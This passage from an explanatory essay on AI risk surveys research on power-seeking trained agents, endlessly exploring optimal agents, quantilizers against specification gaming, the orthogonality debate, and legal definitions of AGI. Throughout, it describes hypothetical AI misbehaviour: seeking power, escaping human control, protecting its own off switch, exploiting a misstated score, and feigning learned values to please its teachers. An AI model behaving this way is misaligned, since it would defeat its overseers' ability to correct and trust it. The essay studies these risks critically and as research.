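Turner and Tadepalli use another video game, Montezuma's Revenge, to connect retargetability with ability. The player starts in a room with a key and can find swords and other items elsewhere. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so changing how many points each item earned could not retarget it to the items elsewhere. An algorithm that explores more widely will stay for the key or leave for a sword, depending on which earns more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will,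 for most rewards, produce agents that tend to seek power in the real world.

This argument needs only a modest kind of generality. The same training method must be able to produce agents that pursue many different outcomes, which is what makes the method useful. It doesn't have to work for every computable outcome, and the agents don't have to find the best way of reaching any of them. So proving that universality and optimality are impossible would not weaken the argument.

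Other objections to the argument are stronger. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results are no cause for concern if an AI shares human interests, if its decisions can't be retargeted, or if they can be retargeted only between immediate actions, not final outcomes. The objection about counting rearrangements also applies to the new version.

In a separate 2022 essay, Turner pointed out another weakness. Reward changes an agent during training, but the trained agent need not have reward as its goal, just as a dog trained with biscuits may still sit on command long after the biscuits stop. Moving from a claim about "most rewards" to one about "most trained agents" therefore requires the further assumption that different rewards would produce correspondingly different goals. Turner and Tadepalli think this is likely but label it speculation.

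### Exploring until something goes wrong

One result about safety does depend on both ideals. The agent Inq eventually becomes optimal in every computable environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that any agent with this guarantee will, with probability 1, end up either "destroyed" or "incapacitated". The proof assumes only that the environment offers no "heaven", meaning no course of action that brings nearly full reward forever.

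The proof considers something the agent has already tried a few times without success, such as pressing a certain button. Some computable environment would have produced exactly the same history so far, but would give full reward forever after one more press. An agent that never pressed the button again would fail to become optimal in that environment, so it must try again to keep its guarantee. The same reasoning applies after every failure, so the agent tries every computable course of action infinitely often, in every kind of situation that keeps coming up.

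One of those courses of action is likely to be fatal. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. Over an unlimited number of attempts, its chance of survival is zero. The agent can avoid this only if it loses the opportunity to get itself destroyed.

Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation because people and machines in the real world could lose the ability to destroy themselves only by losing most of their other abilities. Staff at psychiatric hospitals know that even a pen can be a deadly weapon. But the mathematics requires only that the danger become inaccessible, so an agent that had somehow made itself perfectly safe would also count as incapacitated.

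As a child, one of them wondered whether people could fly if they jumped from high enough. It seemed very unlikely, but the only way to be sure was to jump. Most people are content not to find out, so they give up any guarantee of becoming optimal in every possible world.

AIXI does not always become optimal either, because in some environments it eventually stops exploring. This looked like a defect when optimality was the goal, but Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable. In their example, one action always earns 0.5. A second action earns nothing at first, but may start to earn 1 from some unknown round onwards. An agent that gives this a 50% chance, with early starts more likely than late ones, should try the second action at once. If it tries the action in round 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever earn anything falls to about 1%. Another attempt is then worth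 at most 0.46 on a scale where the safe action is worth 0.5, so the agent maximises its expected reward by stopping, even though it might then be wrong forever.

The theorem also shows why it matters which environments the agent considers possible. Much research on learning by reward assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible and endless exploration does little harm. Cohen and colleagues warn that methods designed on this assumption may fail catastrophically where it is false. An agent that ruled out the environments in which one more jump leads to heaven would have no reason to jump. The danger comes from requiring the agent to become optimal eventually without letting it rule out any environment.

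The paper's alternative, an agent called Mentee, gives up the guarantee of becoming optimal. To explore, it lets a mentor, perhaps a human, choose the action. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. In a simple simulated environment with traps, it did better than both its mentor and the existing agents that are guaranteed to become optimal. Mentee is an idealised design that considers every computable environment, and it is only as safe as its mentor. Still, doing at least as well as a trusted person is a useful standard, and it doesn't require universal competence or the best possible decisions.

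No computable agent can become optimal in every computable environment, so nobody will build a machine that meets the theorem's conditions exactly. The result is better read as a warning about what to require of a machine than as a forecast of what AI systems will do.

### Stopping short of the best action

An agent can also cause harm by succeeding too well at a badly stated goal. Suppose someone tells an agent to make money on the stock market but forgets to say that it must not cause a crash. If a crash is the most profitable option, an optimal agent will cause one. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there, for an agent that deliberately does less than its best.

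Taylor's agent, a quantilizer, needs a trusted source of actions, such as a record of what people do in similar situations. It ranks these actions by how well they serve the stated goal, then picks at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 0.1, it picks from the best 10%, keeping the relative probabilities those actions had in the source. If *q* is 1, it imitates the source. As *q* approaches zero, it ends up choosing the best action in the source.

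Picking from the top tenth can make an action at most ten times as likely as it was before. In general, the probability of each action rises by a factor of at most 1/*q*, and so

expected harm ≤ (expected harm from the trusted source) / *q*.

If one of 1,000 equally likely actions causes a disaster with 1 unit of harm and the rest are harmless, choosing at random does 0.001 units of harm on average. If the disastrous action is among the 100 most profitable, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 will pick it 1% of the time, so its expected harm is 0.01, the maximum the formula allows. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which action is disastrous. If the disastrous action is the most profitable, an agent that maximises profit will choose it every time, for an expected harm of 1.

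Simon's satisficer, which takes the first option that is good enough, has no such protection. Building a powerful maximiser and handing it the job could be good enough. A quantilizer is much less likely to do this, provided that such actions are rare in its trusted source.

However, the guarantee depends on how safe the source is. If the harm from the source averages 0.2, the formula with *q* = 0.1 gives a limit of 2, which is no help when the worst disaster counts as 1. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. Suppose a disaster takes six steps, and at each one a person would take the harmful option one time in ten. A person would complete all six only once in a million times. But if the harmful option forms the top tenth at each step, a quantilizer that chooses each step separately will always take it. Choosing among complete plans would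 limit the chance of disaster to ten in a million, but the quantilizer would then need a trusted source of complete plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient way to compute the policy, assuming the costs are independent of each other.

A less obvious failure arises when the stated goal leaves out benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of a trusted person's actions do 100 units of good and the other half do 100 units of harm, none of which the stated goal counts, so the average uncounted effect is zero. If the harmful half ranks higher on the stated goal, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 will do 100 units of harm every time. In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the unstated benefits have an upper limit. If both benefits and harms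 are unlimited, only imitation guarantees anything. If the harms are limited but the benefits are not, either imitation or maximising gives the best guarantee.

Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with misleading goals. In one, the program received points for leaning forward although its real task was to hop along. In another, a pinball program could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers didn't want. Programs that maximised the stated score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better at the real tasks. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only at hopping, with *q* = 0.01, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. These were small experiments with five runs each, so they are weak evidence of how the method would work in a powerful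 system.

If intelligence required optimal decisions, a quantilizer would be less intelligent, and safety would always require giving up some intelligence. If intelligence requires only a sufficient standard of performance, a machine can be both generally intelligent and deliberately restrained. Restraint still reduces performance, and someone competing with a rival that maximises may be reluctant to accept the loss.

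### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The best-known argument for catastrophic risk doesn't mention optimal policies. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal. (This is the "orthogonality thesis" of the philosopher Nick Bostrom.)
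3. Therefore superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

They think each premise is true, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each, and if so, the conclusion doesn't follow. In the first premise it means general intelligence, like human intelligence but greater. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition.

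Müller and Cannon then try each meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If it means general intelligence, the second premise is doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for ethical reasons, and a mind far better than ours at everything should be able to do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first premise is doubtful, because superhuman chess programs already have plenty of it and threaten nobody. Such a program deals only with the game. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. But Müller and Cannon argue that a machine able to think about things outside the game should also be able to ask whether winning matters so much. They find it arbitrary to allow the first kind of thought and exclude the second.

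The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that this line is unnecessary because instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It can consider whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, but it can only judge "better" by the number of paperclips. By that standard, changing its goal is nearly always a mistake. An exception would be if a stronger AI offered it a huge number of paperclips in return for changing. So a machine with no interest in ethics may still be able to think about it.

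Häggström has the stronger argument about what is possible. Someone can understand vegetarianism perfectly well and still eat meat. But he assumes an agent with one clear and final goal, while people have many goals and can use some of them to criticise others. He regards this human flexibility as a kind of confusion that a superintelligent machine would lack. It is an open question whether trained AI systems would resemble the paperclip maker or us. Häggström also leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that might change the machine's mind.

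The orthogonality thesis is only that intelligence and bad goals can go together. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend this weak claim and then rely on a stronger one, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than the arguments justify. Showing that a bad outcome is possible is enough to call it a risk, but not enough to estimate how large the risk is.

Even Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do severe, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly.

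### How much breadth is dangerous?

Neither side of that dispute has to assume universal competence. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This is a very high standard, but far short of success in every computable environment. The argument about losing control requires even less, as Bostrom and, more recently, Yudkowsky and Soares have recognised. A machine would need enough ability in the domains that matter for gaining and keeping control, and weakness in unrelated domains would not make it less dangerous.

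The chess program shows that some breadth is necessary, because a system that can't represent the off switch can't plan to protect it. But breaking into computers, persuading people, earning money and making long plans are together a tiny part of what humans can do, and an even smaller part of all computable tasks. Since the abilities of AI systems are uneven, one system could be far above human level in all four and still be worse than a child at some ordinary task. It would therefore be a mistake to wait until a system matches people at everything before taking precautions.

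Yampolskiy expects a truly general system to be harder to control than a human-level one. This makes sense for a system that could learn anything another agent can, because it would have skills that no human could acquire or supervise. But no one could build such a system. A useful version of his concern is about particular abilities that people lack, since a system can have some of these without having them all.

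Eric Drexler questions a different assumption, that broad ability must belong to a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a collection of AI services could do a very wide range of jobs, including developing new services, much as a city has bakers, surgeons and tax advisers without anyone having to do all three jobs. Together, the services could be as general as anyone wanted without any single agent having both general abilities and a long-term goal of its own.

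If Drexler is right, universality need not bring danger, because a collection of services could be more capable than any individual agent and still have no interest in its own survival. This is a real alternative, but it depends on people's choices. A customer who has to coordinate 50 services may well prefer one agent that runs them all. And if people can direct a collection towards almost any result, they can also direct it towards a harmful one.

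### Education or proof?

Those who imagine an optimal agent with a fixed goal naturally want to prove that the goal is safe before switching the agent on. In a published dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, Wang held that education, not proof, makes an adaptive system safe. This follows from his definition of intelligence, which requires a system to stay open to new experience. NARS's beliefs and goals at any time depend on its experience, so its initial design can't determine how it will behave ten years later.

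Legg's limit on what anyone can prove about very general predictors gives Wang some support. But proofs about safety don't always require a complete account of what a system will learn. For example, the bound on a quantilizer's expected harm holds whatever its stated goal is, as long as the trusted source is safe.

Education sometimes fails even with children, who already have a human capacity for affection, shame and sympathy. A machine might learn which answers please its teachers without acquiring the values behind them. Someone who accepts Wang's account of intelligence therefore still needs a way to find out what the system has learned, and to stop it if its education has failed.

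### Definitions in laws and contracts

Philosophers can leave the boundary of general intelligence vague, but a law or a contract has to apply to some systems and not others. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Both phrases allow for degrees, and competent performance can fall far short of the best possible. If the Act had required competence at every task, it would have applied to no model. As written, it clearly applies to the large models behind chatbots, though lawyers can argue about borderline cases.

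A test of generality can also miss dangerous narrow systems. A program that only designed poisons would not show significant generality, so it would need a rule about the harm it could do.

A contract's definition of AGI can determine who gets paid. Microsoft's rights under its partnership with OpenAI depended partly on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, and in October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement that it had. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", so a system could qualify and still fail at a good deal of work. If the standard were universal competence, the panel could never confirm that OpenAI had met it. A company that stops receiving payments when AGI arrives therefore has a financial reason to prefer a demanding definition, while its partner has a reason to prefer an easy one.

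A ban on a kind of AI needs a definition that applies before anyone has built it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would prohibit superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason magazine, 2026). As the headline suggests, a list of precursors can be broad enough to cover systems already in use. A ban limited to universal or optimal machines would be too narrow, because it would prohibit only machines that nobody can build.
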